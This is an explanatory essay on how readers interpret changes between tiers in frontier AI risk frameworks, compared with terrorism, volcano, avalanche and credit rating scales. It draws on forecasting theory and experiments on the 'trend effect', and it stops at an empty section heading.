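# How audiences read changes between tiers in frontier AI risk classifications

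## What risk tiers are and why a rating changes

A risk tier is one step on an ordered scale of risk, danger or capability. Public agencies have long used such scales to warn people about terrorist attacks, volcanoes and avalanches. The companies that build the most capable AI models have used them since 2023. Anthropic published the first such scheme in September of that year, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others followed. Each tier has a threshold, the stated condition for entering it. A rating is the tier that an issuer assigns to a particular model, place or period.

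Rating changes make news. People may take a move to a higher (more serious) or lower tier as a sign that things are getting worse or better, in addition to what the new tier itself means. Whether they do, and whether they are right to, depends on what the scale measures and why the issuer changed the rating, both of which are easy to miss in a headline.

### The AI developers' scales

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers, High and Critical, based on what a model could do, or help someone do, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a Critical model would open a new kind of route. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or badly hurts thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

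In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can give meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a known weapon. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can run the whole process of making a weapon without human help once someone connects it to the right equipment. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit useful flaws. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened systems and turn them into working attacks without human guidance, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal. In self-improvement, a model is High if its effect is roughly that of giving each OpenAI researcher a strong engineer as an assistant, and Critical if it can fully automate AI research.

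A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. High has been the lowest tier since April 2025, when OpenAI dropped Low and Medium because they had played no part in its decisions. A model's first rating in any area is therefore already a serious one, and no lower ratings show a model approaching it.

The rating is a judgement informed by automated tests, for which OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores with other evidence, such as expert probing of the model, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since better tools and prompting may later reveal more of them. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of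 cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a revision of the framework is coming, but the April 2025 version still appeared to be the latest published in early December 2026.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a second set of tiers, numbered 1 to 3, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules. The same model can therefore hold two ratings from OpenAI. The framework's top cyber tier has almost the same wording as Critical but a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident.

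Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead defines its tiers, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), as sets of protections. Under the ASL-2 Standard, Anthropic trains a model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and guards against opportunistic theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The ASL-3 Standard must protect against sophisticated non-state attackers. It adds classifiers that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones, along with more than 100 security controls. Capability still matters, because Anthropic must apply the higher standard once a model crosses a capability threshold.

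Anthropic stopped specifying ever-higher levels of this ladder in February 2026 but kept its ASL-3 protections, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. The current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has four unnumbered capability thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, help with novel kinds, AI systems so trusted and well-placed that they could commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research. For each one, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do, which is mostly to make a strong argument that the danger is under control. That version was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December.

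Google DeepMind, the maker of Gemini, uses critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines these as the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took measures against it. The company sets separate levels for each area, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and runs early-warning tests meant to alert it before a model reaches one.

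### Attacks, volcanoes and avalanches

The British terrorism threat level has five tiers. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, a group of analysts within the security service MI5, sets the national level. Low means an attack is highly unlikely, Moderate that it is possible but not likely, Substantial that it is likely, Severe that it is highly likely, and Critical that it is highly likely in the near future. The last step is odd because Severe and Critical differ only in timing.

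The US Geological Survey gives each volcano it monitors one of four alert levels: Normal, Advisory, Watch or Warning. The levels reflect both what the volcano is doing now and what it may do soon. A Watch can mean growing unrest with a greater chance of eruption, or an eruption already under way that poses little hazard. Two of the definitions also depend on whether the volcano has moved up or down to that level. A volcano raised to Advisory is showing unrest above its usual background, while one lowered to Advisory has become much quieter, and scientists are watching in case activity increases again. A reader cannot tell which meaning of "Advisory" applies without knowing the previous level.

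Avalanche forecasters in Europe and North America use five danger levels: Low, Moderate, Considerable, High, and a top level called Very High in Europe and Extreme in North America. A rating covers one region for a short period, often a day. Forecasters base it on how easily the snow will release, how common the weak spots are and how big the avalanches could get. Danger rises much faster than the level numbers do, so level 3 (Considerable) is much more dangerous than its position in the middle of the scale suggests.

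| Scale | Tiers | What a tier is about | What gets the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High, Critical | What a model could do, before safeguards | A model |
| Anthropic's AI Safety Levels | ASL-2 and ASL-3 in practice | Which protections are in force | A model as Anthropic runs it |
| Google DeepMind's critical capability levels | Separate levels for each area | What a model could do, before safeguards | A model |
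| UK terrorism threat level | Low to Critical (five) | How likely an attack is, and how soon | A country |
| US volcanic alert level | Normal to Warning (four) | Present activity and the chance of an eruption | A volcano |
| Avalanche danger scale | 1 to 5 | Present danger to people in the terrain | A region, for a short period |

The word "critical" means different things on different scales. On the UK terrorism scale it means that an attack is probably coming soon, while on OpenAI's scale it describes an ability, whether or not anyone ever uses it. Britain has held its Critical level for only days at a time, since a warning of an imminent attack soon goes out of date, but an AI model rated Critical stays Critical because a finished model does not lose the ability that led to the rating. Google DeepMind puts "critical" in the name of every one of its levels, including some that are closer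 to OpenAI's High. Someone who knows the word from terrorism warnings and reads it in a story about an AI model could easily conclude that a cyberattack is days away.

### Capability, safeguards and what is left over

Tier announcements involve three distinct measures: a model's capability, its safeguards, and its residual risk. OpenAI's High and Critical are capability tiers, based on what a model could do before safeguards are taken into account. OpenAI measures this by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses requests on safety grounds. Anthropic's ASL-3 is a safeguard tier, which describes the protections in place. Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards. It is presumably what most people outside the companies want to know about, but it has no tier. OpenAI assesses it in an internal report on safeguards and decides whether it is acceptable. Anthropic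 discusses it at length in its published risk reports.

The three can move in different directions. Suppose a new model doubles the chance of success for any attacker who gets past the safeguards, while better safeguards cut the number who get past by three quarters. The model goes up a capability tier, but the risk from misuse halves. If the safeguards had cut that number by only a third, the risk would have risen by a third and the rating would have been the same. Capability and safeguards both changed with GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in cybersecurity and judged the safeguards good enough for release. It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Someone who took Critical for a measure of residual risk would find that baffling or scandalous. One can doubt OpenAI's judgement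 of its own safeguards, but the release doesn't contradict the rating, because the rating measures capability.

Readers can reasonably take a move to a higher safeguard tier as good or bad news. A move from ASL-2 to ASL-3, for example, means the model gets stronger protection, but it also suggests that Anthropic thinks the model may need it.

Journalists sometimes confuse capability with risk. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing models it judged to be "high risk", and perhaps even "critical risk". The revised framework's tiers were High *capability* and Critical *capability*. The mistake is understandable because the first version, from December 2023, used the same tier names for levels of risk, which OpenAI scored both before and after safeguards.

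### Four reasons for a change

The most obvious reason for a rating to change is that the thing being rated has changed. A volcano alert may go up because magma is rising, an avalanche rating because half a metre of snow has fallen, and a terrorism threat level because a group has obtained explosives. A released AI model mostly stays the same, but its circumstances can change. OpenAI may need to reassess an existing model if the company starts letting customers retrain the model or publishes its weights.

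A rating can also change because the evidence has changed, as when an informant reveals a plot that is already months old. Astra's rating changed in this way. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that the model was Critical, and by 1 September, after more tests and expert assessments, it had concluded that the model was. Some development work on Astra continued in between, so the model may have changed a little too, but OpenAI attributed the new rating to evidence. These first two reasons are hard to separate for AI. If engineers build better tools around an old model and it can suddenly do more, one may say either that the system has improved or that people have found out what it could always do.

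Third, an issuer may assign a higher tier as a precaution, because it cannot rule that tier out, even though it has not established that the tier applies. Suppose wrongly choosing the lower tier would do ten times as much harm as wrongly choosing the higher one. To minimise expected harm, the issuer should choose the higher tier once its probability passes 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. If the true probability were usually near that threshold, most of these ratings would turn out to be too high, but the policy would still be sensible. Anthropic's first use of ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, was precautionary. The company had not determined that the model needed the protections, and it said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

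AI testing makes precautionary ratings likely. OpenAI explains that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but doing well on them doesn't show that it has. When a strong model scores too high for these tests to rule that out, the tests that could confirm it has reached the threshold will usually not have been built yet.

Finally, the issuer may have revised the scale. A change in what the tiers mean or require can move a model across a threshold even if there is nothing new about the model or the evidence. For example, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons before publishing its *Risk Report* (2026) in August.

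A rating often changes for more than one of these reasons. OpenAI's announcement of 7 August, for example, was based on both new test results and precaution. But each reason supports a different conclusion. If the thing being rated has changed, it may well keep changing. If the issuer acted from precaution, the next piece of evidence could bring the rating back down. If the issuer revised the scale, readers may not be able to infer anything about danger from the new rating.

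### One volcano, many models

A hazard rating tracks one place over time. Avalanche levels on consecutive days cover the same slopes and largely the same snow, so a new level describes a change in conditions there. AI developers usually rate each new model once, around its release, so people who say that OpenAI "went from High to Critical" are comparing two models rather than describing a change in one. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) makes this comparison, stating that earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been High and that the new one might be Critical.

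This matters most when a rating appears to fall. In October 2025 Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, under ASL-2, five months after it had put the larger Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic had added a weaker model to its range while still selling the stronger ones, but anyone reading the announcements in date order would have seen a fall. The latest rating is the one to look at for a volcano, but a developer may have several models in use, and the highest rating among them is usually more informative than the latest.

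The exceptions, where a single model's rating changes, are the cases closest to a hazard warning. Astra moved from "cannot rule out" to "meets" over three and a half weeks. If Anthropic had withdrawn ASL-3 from Opus 4, that would have been a true downward move.

### Who issues AI ratings and who reads them

No government appears to publish tiered danger ratings of individual AI models. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, putting the most capable general-purpose models into a single class "with systemic risk". The Act's better-known risk tiers apply to uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test models and publish some of their findings, but they do not assign tiers. Even where the law requires a risk framework, as in California, the developer writes the tiers and applies them to its own products.

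So the issuer has a stake in the rating that MI5's analysts and the Geological Survey's volcanologists do not have. Raising a rating can oblige a company to delay a product or pay for more security. Williams and Freund report that one of Anthropic's arguments for revising its policy in 2026 was that costly obligations at the higher thresholds had given it a reason not to declare that a model had reached them. If that is right, a higher rating from a company is somewhat stronger evidence of increased risk than one from a disinterested agency, and an unchanged rating is weaker evidence that the risk has not increased. Publicity could give a company the opposite incentive, since a frightening rating also advertises a powerful product.

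People read a rating for different reasons. OpenAI said in its August announcement that it wanted to inform the public and "the safety and security communities". Members of the public mostly want to know whether to worry, and they usually hear of a rating through journalists, who have to turn a defined term into a headline. Security staff have to decide which systems to repair first and estimate how soon attackers might have similar tools. Officials need to know whether a legal duty applies or a new rule is due.

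Investors are a newer audience. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a brief AI-written item on a Swedish news site, relayed a Financial Times report in November that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy just before its stock-market flotation. This is weak evidence of how investors react, but it does mean that people pricing the company's shares had access to the announcement. They might take a higher tier as a sign of a better product as readily as a sign of greater danger.

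## What a change of tier should tell a careful reader

When an issuer moves a rating from tier 2 to tier 3, readers learn both the new tier and the direction of the change. If the rating is a well-made forecast, the direction doesn't help predict what comes next. Most ratings are cruder, and for those the direction does help, though not always in the way people would guess.

### Good forecasts have no predictable next move

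Suppose a volcanologist puts the chance of an eruption this year at 40 per cent, but expects next month's figure to be 50 per cent on average. The volcanologist then already has grounds for saying 50 per cent, and should say it now. Forecasters who use all their evidence can expect to change their minds, but not in one direction on average. If p(t) is the probability given at time t, then

E[p(t+1) | what is known at t] = p(t)

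where E stands for the average over everything the forecaster might learn in between, weighted by how likely it is.

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. In 1987, the economist William Nordhaus turned the property into a test of economic forecasts. Probability forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, whatever the earlier forecasts were. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) proved in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* that a series of forecasts is calibrated exactly when the forecasts, followed by the outcome, form a martingale.

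*Efficient probability sequences* (Regnier, 2014) showed that a good forecaster's earlier forecasts add no information to the latest one. When such a forecaster says 40 per cent, the event should be equally common whether the previous figure was 20 or 60. If it were more common after a rise, anyone could improve the forecasts by increasing them slightly after each rise, which would mean the forecaster had left some evidence unused. Readers of good forecasts therefore have no reason to expect one revision to be followed by another in the same direction (the trend effect), or to let the earlier figure pull their view of the present danger back towards it (averaging).

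A revision can still be a reason to expect more revisions. Lin, Sheng and Goel (2021) compare two forecasts of a 50 per cent chance of rain in a week's time. One is equally likely to become 25 or 75 per cent tomorrow, while the other will stay at 50. A rating that has just changed because a new round of tests has begun may well change again, like the first forecast, but readers can't infer from this which way it will go.

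The rule is also about averages, and the most *likely* next move is sometimes quite predictable. In early 2025 astronomers were tracking an asteroid called 2024 YR4, which had a small chance of hitting Earth in 2032. According to Sky at Night Magazine, the published probability rose from 1.2 per cent on 29 January to 2.3 per cent on 7 February and 3.1 per cent on 18 February, then fell to 1.5 per cent a day later and 0.005 per cent by 23 February. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this as a familiar pattern. New observations shrink the range of possible orbits, and while Earth stays within that range, a growing share of the remaining orbits hit it, so the probability rises until Earth falls outside the range and then drops sharply.

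Suppose a probability of 1 per cent has a four-in-five chance of rising to 1.25 per cent at the next observation and a one-in-five chance of dropping to zero. The average is still 1 per cent, as the rule requires. Someone who predicts a rise will usually be right, but has no reason to be more worried. Doob's inequality, which *Defensive forecasting* applies to the testing of forecasters, also limits how often large rises can happen. A calibrated probability of 1.2 per cent will reach 3.1 per cent at most 39 per cent of the time (1.2 divided by 3.1).

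In hindsight, good forecasts often look as though they had a trend, because the probability given to an event that does happen must end at 100 per cent and so must rise overall. Regnier reproduces the US National Hurricane Center's forecasts of tropical-storm-force winds in New York as Hurricane Sandy approached in 2012. For the 24 hours from the morning of 29 October, the successive probabilities were 14, 31, 42, 80 and 92 per cent, and the winds arrived. For the preceding 24 hours they were 6, 6, 11 and 4 per cent, and there were no such winds. On 27 October both probabilities had just risen, and nothing in the rises showed which would continue.

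Too much movement is itself a warning sign. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) showed that a rational person's beliefs should move, on average, only as much as they become more certain. A forecaster who goes from 50 per cent to 80 and back to 50 has moved a lot and ended up as unsure as before. That can happen once through bad luck, but if it keeps happening, the forecaster is overreacting to news.

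Real forecasters don't always meet the standard. Regnier (2018), in *Probability Forecasts Made at Multiple Lead Times*, tested the hurricane centre's wind forecasts and some statistical election forecasts against it, and found evidence that both could be improved without any new data. If a forecaster has a record of reacting slowly, a reader can reasonably expect a rise to continue, but it takes many forecasts to establish such a record.

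Finally, the rule only holds for a fixed question. "Does this model meet the Critical threshold?" is fixed, so a company's probability that the answer is yes should not change predictably. "How capable is the newest model?" refers to a different model after every release, so the answer can rise predictably for years. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith in effect applied this distinction to people who become much more worried about AI each time a better model comes out. Their reaction makes sense if the model is better than they expected, but if they could see the improvement coming, they should have been worried already.

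### What direction adds when tiers are wide

A tier is less informative than a probability because it covers a range. If an issuer scores danger from 0 to 100 but publishes only the tier, knowing whether the tier rose or fell helps readers estimate where in the range the score lies.

Suppose tier 2 covers scores from 20 to 40, tier 3 from 40 to 60 and tier 4 from 60 to 80. The old score is equally likely to be anywhere in its tier, and between ratings it changes by an amount equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to +10. Only scores above 30 can then cross from tier 2 into tier 3. A score of 39 crosses almost half the time and can land as high as 49, while a score of 31 crosses only if it rises by more than 9, and lands no higher than 41. The new scores are therefore concentrated near 40, and their density falls in a straight line to zero at 50. Their average is a third of the way from 40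 to 50, at 43.3. By the same reasoning, scores that have come down from tier 4 average 56.7.

So the rating that has just fallen to tier 3 indicates more danger than the one that has just risen to it, by 13.3 points in a tier 20 points wide. In this case a reader who averages ranks the two correctly, but one who takes the upward move as a sign of greater present danger reverses them.

The no-predictable-change rule applies to probabilities but not to tier labels. The score is as likely to rise as to fall from here, but its next change of tier is more likely to be downward. At the next step, a score that has just risen from tier 2 to tier 3 has a one in three chance of dropping back and no chance of reaching tier 4. If the steps continue in the same way, its next change of tier will be upward only about one time in four.

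These results assume that the score changes in small steps. If it could change by up to 40 points either way, scores entering tier 3 from above or below would be spread evenly across the tier and average 50, so knowing the direction of the change would not help a reader judge where in the tier the score lies. Large steps may well describe AI models better, since a developer's next model can be far more capable than its last. The results also assume that the issuer changes the tier as soon as the score crosses the line.

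### When the danger is rising

The scores so far had no drift, meaning no real tendency to rise or fall over time. Many quantities do drift, which doesn't conflict with the rule about forecasts. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, point out that most measured series change in partly predictable ways, but good forecasts of a series' value on a given date don't, because the forecaster has already allowed for the predictable part.

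Suppose the score now drifts up by 6 points per step, so that steps range from −4 to +16, and everything else stays the same. A score that has just risen from tier 2 is between 40 and 56 and averages 45.3, so its expected value after the next step is 51.3. A score that has just fallen from tier 4 is at most 4 points below the tier 4 line and averages 58.7, so its expected value after the next step is 64.7, which is back in tier 4.

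| Move into tier 3 | Expected score now | Expected score after the next step | Chance the next step reverses the move | Chance the next step continues it into another tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up from tier 2, no drift | 43.3 | 43.3 | 33% | 0% |
| Down from tier 4, no drift | 56.7 | 56.7 | 33% | 0% |
| Up from tier 2, drift of +6 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 5% | 11% |
| Down from tier 4, drift of +6 | 58.7 | 64.7 | 73% | 0% |

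When danger drifts upward over time, a reader is right to expect it to keep rising after a move to a higher tier, though the drift would have justified that expectation without the move. The same drift makes a move to a lower tier likely to reverse, so a reader who treats such a move as the start of a decline is badly wrong.

That assumes the reader knows about the drift, but readers are often unsure, and then the move itself is evidence of drift. In this example, a score in tier 2 moves up on 12.5 per cent of steps without drift and on 32 per cent with it. A reader who began with even odds should therefore put the chance of drift at 72 per cent after seeing an upward move, and expect the score to rise by a further 4.3 points. This is the strongest argument I know of for something like the trend effect, and it rests on one observation.

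A downward move is rare under drift (2 per cent of steps, against 12.5 per cent without it), so it should cut the same reader's estimate of the chance of drift to 14 per cent. The expected next score is then 57.8, still in tier 3, and the chance of a reversal is 39 per cent rather than 73.

None of this applies to a published forecast. A good forecaster who sees a score of 45.3 and knows about the drift will already forecast 51.3 for the next step, so the forecast doesn't change when the score rises to 51.3.

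### Issuers that wait

Credit ratings provide a long record of companies entering tiers from both directions. The tiers sort borrowers by how likely they are to default, so a downgrade is a move to a higher-risk tier. Newly downgraded companies appear to be among the riskier ones in their new tier, whereas the worked example without drift implies that they should be among the safer ones.

Fledelius, Lando and Nielsen (2004), in *Non-parametric analysis of rating transition and default data*, followed American companies that the agency Moody's rated between 1986 and 2002, concentrating on Baa1, a middle tier. Companies downgraded into Baa1 were significantly more likely to be downgraded again than companies upgraded into it, but the difference disappeared after two to three years. Güttler and Raupach (2008), in *The impact of downward rating momentum on credit portfolio risk*, found a similar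 pattern in Standard & Poor's ratings from 1996 to 2005. In CCC, the lowest tier short of default, the estimated yearly default rate was 47.2 per cent for companies that had been downgraded into it and 19.9 per cent for the rest. Most of the rest had started in CCC and none had been upgraded into it, so this comparison doesn't show how downgraded companies differ from upgraded ones.

The way agencies decide probably explains part of this. Moody's has said that it changes a rating only when it is unlikely to reverse the change soon, and Fledelius and colleagues think their results fit this policy better than a habit of spreading one large downgrade over several small ones. Waiting can reverse the result of the worked example. Suppose the issuer raises a rating from tier 2 to tier 3 only once the score passes 50, and lowers one from tier 4 to tier 3 only once it drops below 50. With the original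 steps, no drift, and old scores spread evenly up to those points, scores now average 53.3 after a move up to tier 3 and 46.7 after a move down to it, so the upward move now indicates greater danger.

Güttler and Raupach also mention two earlier studies that found no such momentum, one of internal ratings and one of a purely score-based system. This supports the idea that the momentum comes at least partly from the agencies' caution, not only from the companies' finances. A reader therefore needs to know when a rater is willing to change a rating before inferring anything from the direction of the change. AI developers have re-rated too few individual models for anyone to work this out from their record.

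### What a precautionary rating establishes

Suppose a lab assigns a higher tier whenever it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that a model meets the threshold. The higher rating by itself then shows only that the lab puts the chance above 10 per cent. The rating would be the same whether the lab's estimate had risen from 9 per cent to 11 or from 2 per cent to 95.

When a lab crosses its 10 per cent cut-off, a reader who knows neither the probability the lab assigned nor how the evidence arrived has no good way to estimate how far above 10 per cent that probability is. If the possible values are spread evenly between 10 and 100 per cent, the average is 55 per cent. If evidence arrives in small pieces, most ratings will come just after the probability passes 10 per cent, and the average will be barely above that.

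The Torino scale for asteroids works similarly, although its level also depends on the asteroid's size. 2024 YR4 reached level 3 when its impact probability passed 1 per cent, according to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026). It was the first asteroid above level 2 since Apophis. That level was alarming by historical standards but compatible with a 97 per cent chance of a miss. Readers could see that a miss was likely because the space agencies also published the probability.

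A precautionary rating is also likely to come back down. If a model has a 12 per cent chance of meeting the threshold, there is an 88 per cent chance that conclusive tests will later show it did not. Withdrawing the rating would not mean the model had become safer or the lab had been wrong to act. If a lab says it uses a 10 per cent cut-off but later tests confirm nearly all of its precautionary ratings, it is probably waiting for stronger evidence than it admits.

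Readers shouldn't ignore a rating just because it is probably too high, since being unprepared may harm them far more than preparing needlessly. But such a rating doesn't justify believing that the dangerous capability exists.

This arithmetic works only if the lab's probabilities are calibrated and the lab sticks to a specific cut-off. The phrase "cannot rule out", which OpenAI used of Astra in August 2026, doesn't give one, because it could mean a probability of 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

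### What the issuer's motives add

A reader who can't check a rating has to consider why the issuer might publish a false one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes credible signals as commitments that would harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backed down. A rating alone doesn't fit this description, but it comes closer if the company has publicly promised to delay a release or add protections at that tier, since the company must then either keep the promise, which costs money, or be seen to break it.

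An announcement of a higher tier can be much stronger evidence from a company that is reluctant to make one than from a company that likes the publicity. Suppose one model in five meets a threshold. For the first company, a higher tier means expense and delay, so it announces one for 60 per cent of the models that meet the threshold and 5 per cent of those that don't. If it announces a higher tier, there is a 75 per cent chance that the model meets the threshold. The second company announces a higher tier for 95 per cent of the models that meet the threshold and 40 per cent of those that don't, so the chance after an announcement is only 37 per cent. But the absence of an announcement is more reassuring from the second company, because the chance is then 2 per cent, compared with nearly 10 per cent for the first.

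The publicity motive is plausible for AI. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction also advertise how powerful the technology is. Most upward moves by AI companies probably involve both motives. Astra's Critical rating required OpenAI to have stronger safeguards, and it also showed customers that the company had never rated a model as this capable.

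The credibility of a rating therefore depends on its net cost to the company. Spending $20 million on safeguards lends little credibility to a rating that brings in $50 million of business. Visible costs count for more than claimed ones, and *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests asking how hard it would be to send a signal without doing what it implies. A company can easily say that a model is dangerous, but it is harder to fake a postponed release or the removal of a feature that customers pay for. The same paper suggests that perverse incentives could change what a signal means over time. If buyers came to treat Critical as a mark of quality, companies would have more to gain from the rating, and readers would learn less from it.

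A company has a motive to move a model down a tier when the lower tier would free it from expensive protections, so that move needs better evidence than one that leaves the protections unchanged.

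## Experiments on the same tier reached from above and from below

In February 2015 the International Research Institute for Climate and Society put the chance of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, developing that season at 48 per cent, down from 63 per cent a month earlier. The best guess for the March figure was also 48 per cent, unless the institute was known to react slowly to evidence. In experiments with forecasts of this kind, most people guess that the figure will fall further. Here they would have been wrong, because the institute announced on 10 March that El Niño had arrived.

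### Guessing the next forecast

Hohle and Teigen (2018), in *When probabilities change*, call this tendency the trend effect. The two psychologists first described it in 2015, after five experiments. In the first three, participants read two forecasts about the year 2100, one made in 2000 and one in 2013, and guessed what a new forecast made in ten years' time would be. Everyone in a comparison saw the same 2013 figure, but the 2000 figure was lower than that for some participants and higher for the rest.

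In the first experiment, 62 students in Oslo read an invented climate scientist's forecasts of sea-level rise and of the chance of about 3°C of warming. In the third, 101 students in Lillehammer read an invented expert's forecasts of Norwegian grain harvests, given to some students as an amount and to others as a probability. The last column of the table below compares the change students expected next with the change they had just read about.

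| Forecast for 2100 | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Average guess at the next figure | Expected change as a share of the last one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-level rise | 20 cm | 40 cm | 50.1 cm | 51% |
| Sea-level rise | 60 cm | 40 cm | 36.9 cm | 16% |
| Chance of about 3°C of warming | 60% | 70% | 75.4% | 54% |
| Chance of about 3°C of warming | 80% | 70% | 62.2% | 78% |
| Grain per 1,000 m² | 400 kg | 500 kg | 512 kg | 12% |
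| Grain per 1,000 m² | 600 kg | 500 kg | 426 kg | 74% |
| Chance of at least 500 kg of grain | 50% | 60% | 65% | 50% |
| Chance of at least 500 kg of grain | 70% | 60% | 48% | 120% |

All eight averages continue in the direction of the last revision, but by very different amounts. Only 16 per cent of students in the first experiment and 13 per cent in the third gave the latest figure as their guess.

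The students' own beliefs explain some of the unevenness. For sea level and grain, they expected changes for the worse to continue more strongly than changes for the better, and most of them were convinced that people are changing the climate. In the first experiment, students with stronger beliefs about climate change tended to expect a higher chance of warming, whichever way the forecast had moved. But beliefs can't explain the trend effect itself. The researchers assigned students to the two directions at random, so a general conviction that things are getting worse should have raised both groups' guesses by about the same amount. The groups still differed by 13 points on the chance of warming.

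People often revise their opinions too little, so the participants might have been correcting for an expert who was slow to change. To check, the researchers repeated the warming forecast experiment with 243 Americans, telling half that the forecast came from a scientist and half that it came from a computer model. The share who expected the trend to continue was 73.3 per cent for the scientist and 68.3 per cent for the computer, a difference that could be due to chance. Only a tenth of the participants stuck with the latest figure. Correcting for human stubbornness therefore explains at most a small part of the result, although some participants may have thought that the institute running the computer model was slow to update it.

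The researchers suggest that people confuse a change in a forecast with a change in the world. If the sea had actually risen from 20 cm to 40 cm above its old level, the cause would probably still be present, so it would be sensible to expect a further rise. A forecast that goes from 20 cm to 40 cm only shows that the forecaster has learned something. People can easily make the same mistake when a lab raises a model's rating because of new evidence.

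Part of the effect may come from the questionnaire. People generally assume that they are told things for a reason, so participants who read an earlier forecast may feel obliged to use it. The researchers raise this possibility, but point out that it doesn't explain why people extended the trend from the earlier figure instead of averaging the two. The effect also may not be just an artefact of the experiment, since a headline saying that a rating has gone "from High to Critical" similarly implies that the old rating matters.

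The 2018 paper tested conditions that might make the effect disappear. The effect persisted when participants had to think about why the forecaster might have revised the figure, so it isn't just due to careless reading. It also persisted when the two forecasts came from different experts. This is further evidence against the idea that people are correcting for one stubborn forecaster, although they might think the second expert relied too heavily on the first.

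The effect disappeared when participants also saw an earlier forecast that didn't fit the trend. People expected a further rise after a change from 60 to 70 per cent, but not if the figure had been 70 per cent before it was 60. Earlier work by Carlson and Shu, on basketball shots and share prices among other things, had suggested that people need about three results in a row to see a streak, but with forecasts two figures are enough.

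This limit on the effect probably matters for public warnings. An avalanche rating may go up and down many times in a winter, so regular readers have often seen it reverse direction. The public history of AI ratings is short, so a first move to Critical looks like a clear step upwards. Even where the full history is irregular, readers of a news story that mentions only the previous and current ratings see a change in a single direction.

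### Three mountains rated yellow

The fourth of the 2015 experiments comes closest to a change of tier because it used colours instead of numbers. In the autumn of 2014, the researchers questioned 78 students in Tromsø and Oslo, shortly after extreme weather had raised fears of landslides in several parts of Norway. They explained that geologists use green for a low, acceptable risk, yellow for a moderate one and red for a high, unacceptable one. The students then read about three fictional mountains that geologists had rated twice, two weeks apart. All three were yellow in the second rating, but in the first, one had been green, one yellow and one red.

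The researchers asked the students to rank the people living below the mountains from most to least worried. Sixty-one per cent ranked those below the mountain that had been green as the most worried, and 28 per cent chose those below the one that had been red. Comparing just these two, 67.6 per cent ranked yellow after green as more worrying than yellow after red. Given the sample size, the true share among similar students could be from about 57 to 78 per cent. A similar majority, 68.9 per cent, ranked yellow after green as more worrying than unchanged yellow.

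The students couldn't give two mountains the same rank, though four of them commented that there should be no difference. A forced ranking turns a slight leaning, or a guess, into a definite answer. If 35 per cent of the students really believed that an upward move was more worrying, and the rest saw no difference and ranked the mountains at random, the result would still be about 67.6 per cent. Random answers alone probably don't explain the result, because 40 per cent of the students chose the same order (green first, then yellow, then red), and chance would give each of the six possible orders about 17 per cent. But the ranking can't show how many people are subject to the trend effect, or how much extra worry an upward move causes.

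The students were also judging *other people's* worry, and their answers may have been correct. Someone who hears that a previously safe mountain has become less safe has new reason to worry, while someone whose mountain has just come down from red may feel relieved. A student could predict both reactions without thinking that the first mountain is more dangerous.

A second question suggests that many of the students did just that. The researchers told them that a landslide had happened, and asked where it would surprise them most and where least. The students split almost evenly between the mountain that had been green, where 48.6 per cent would be more surprised by a landslide, and the one that had been red, where 51.4 per cent would be. But 71.4 per cent would be less surprised by a landslide on the mountain that had been red than on the one that had been yellow all along. This looks more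 like averaging, with the students treating the earlier red rating as a reason to expect a landslide. Surprise is a rough measure of how likely people think something is, but these answers came from the same students in the same questionnaire, and they do not support the idea that the students thought the upward move meant more danger.

### Rising and falling earthquake risk

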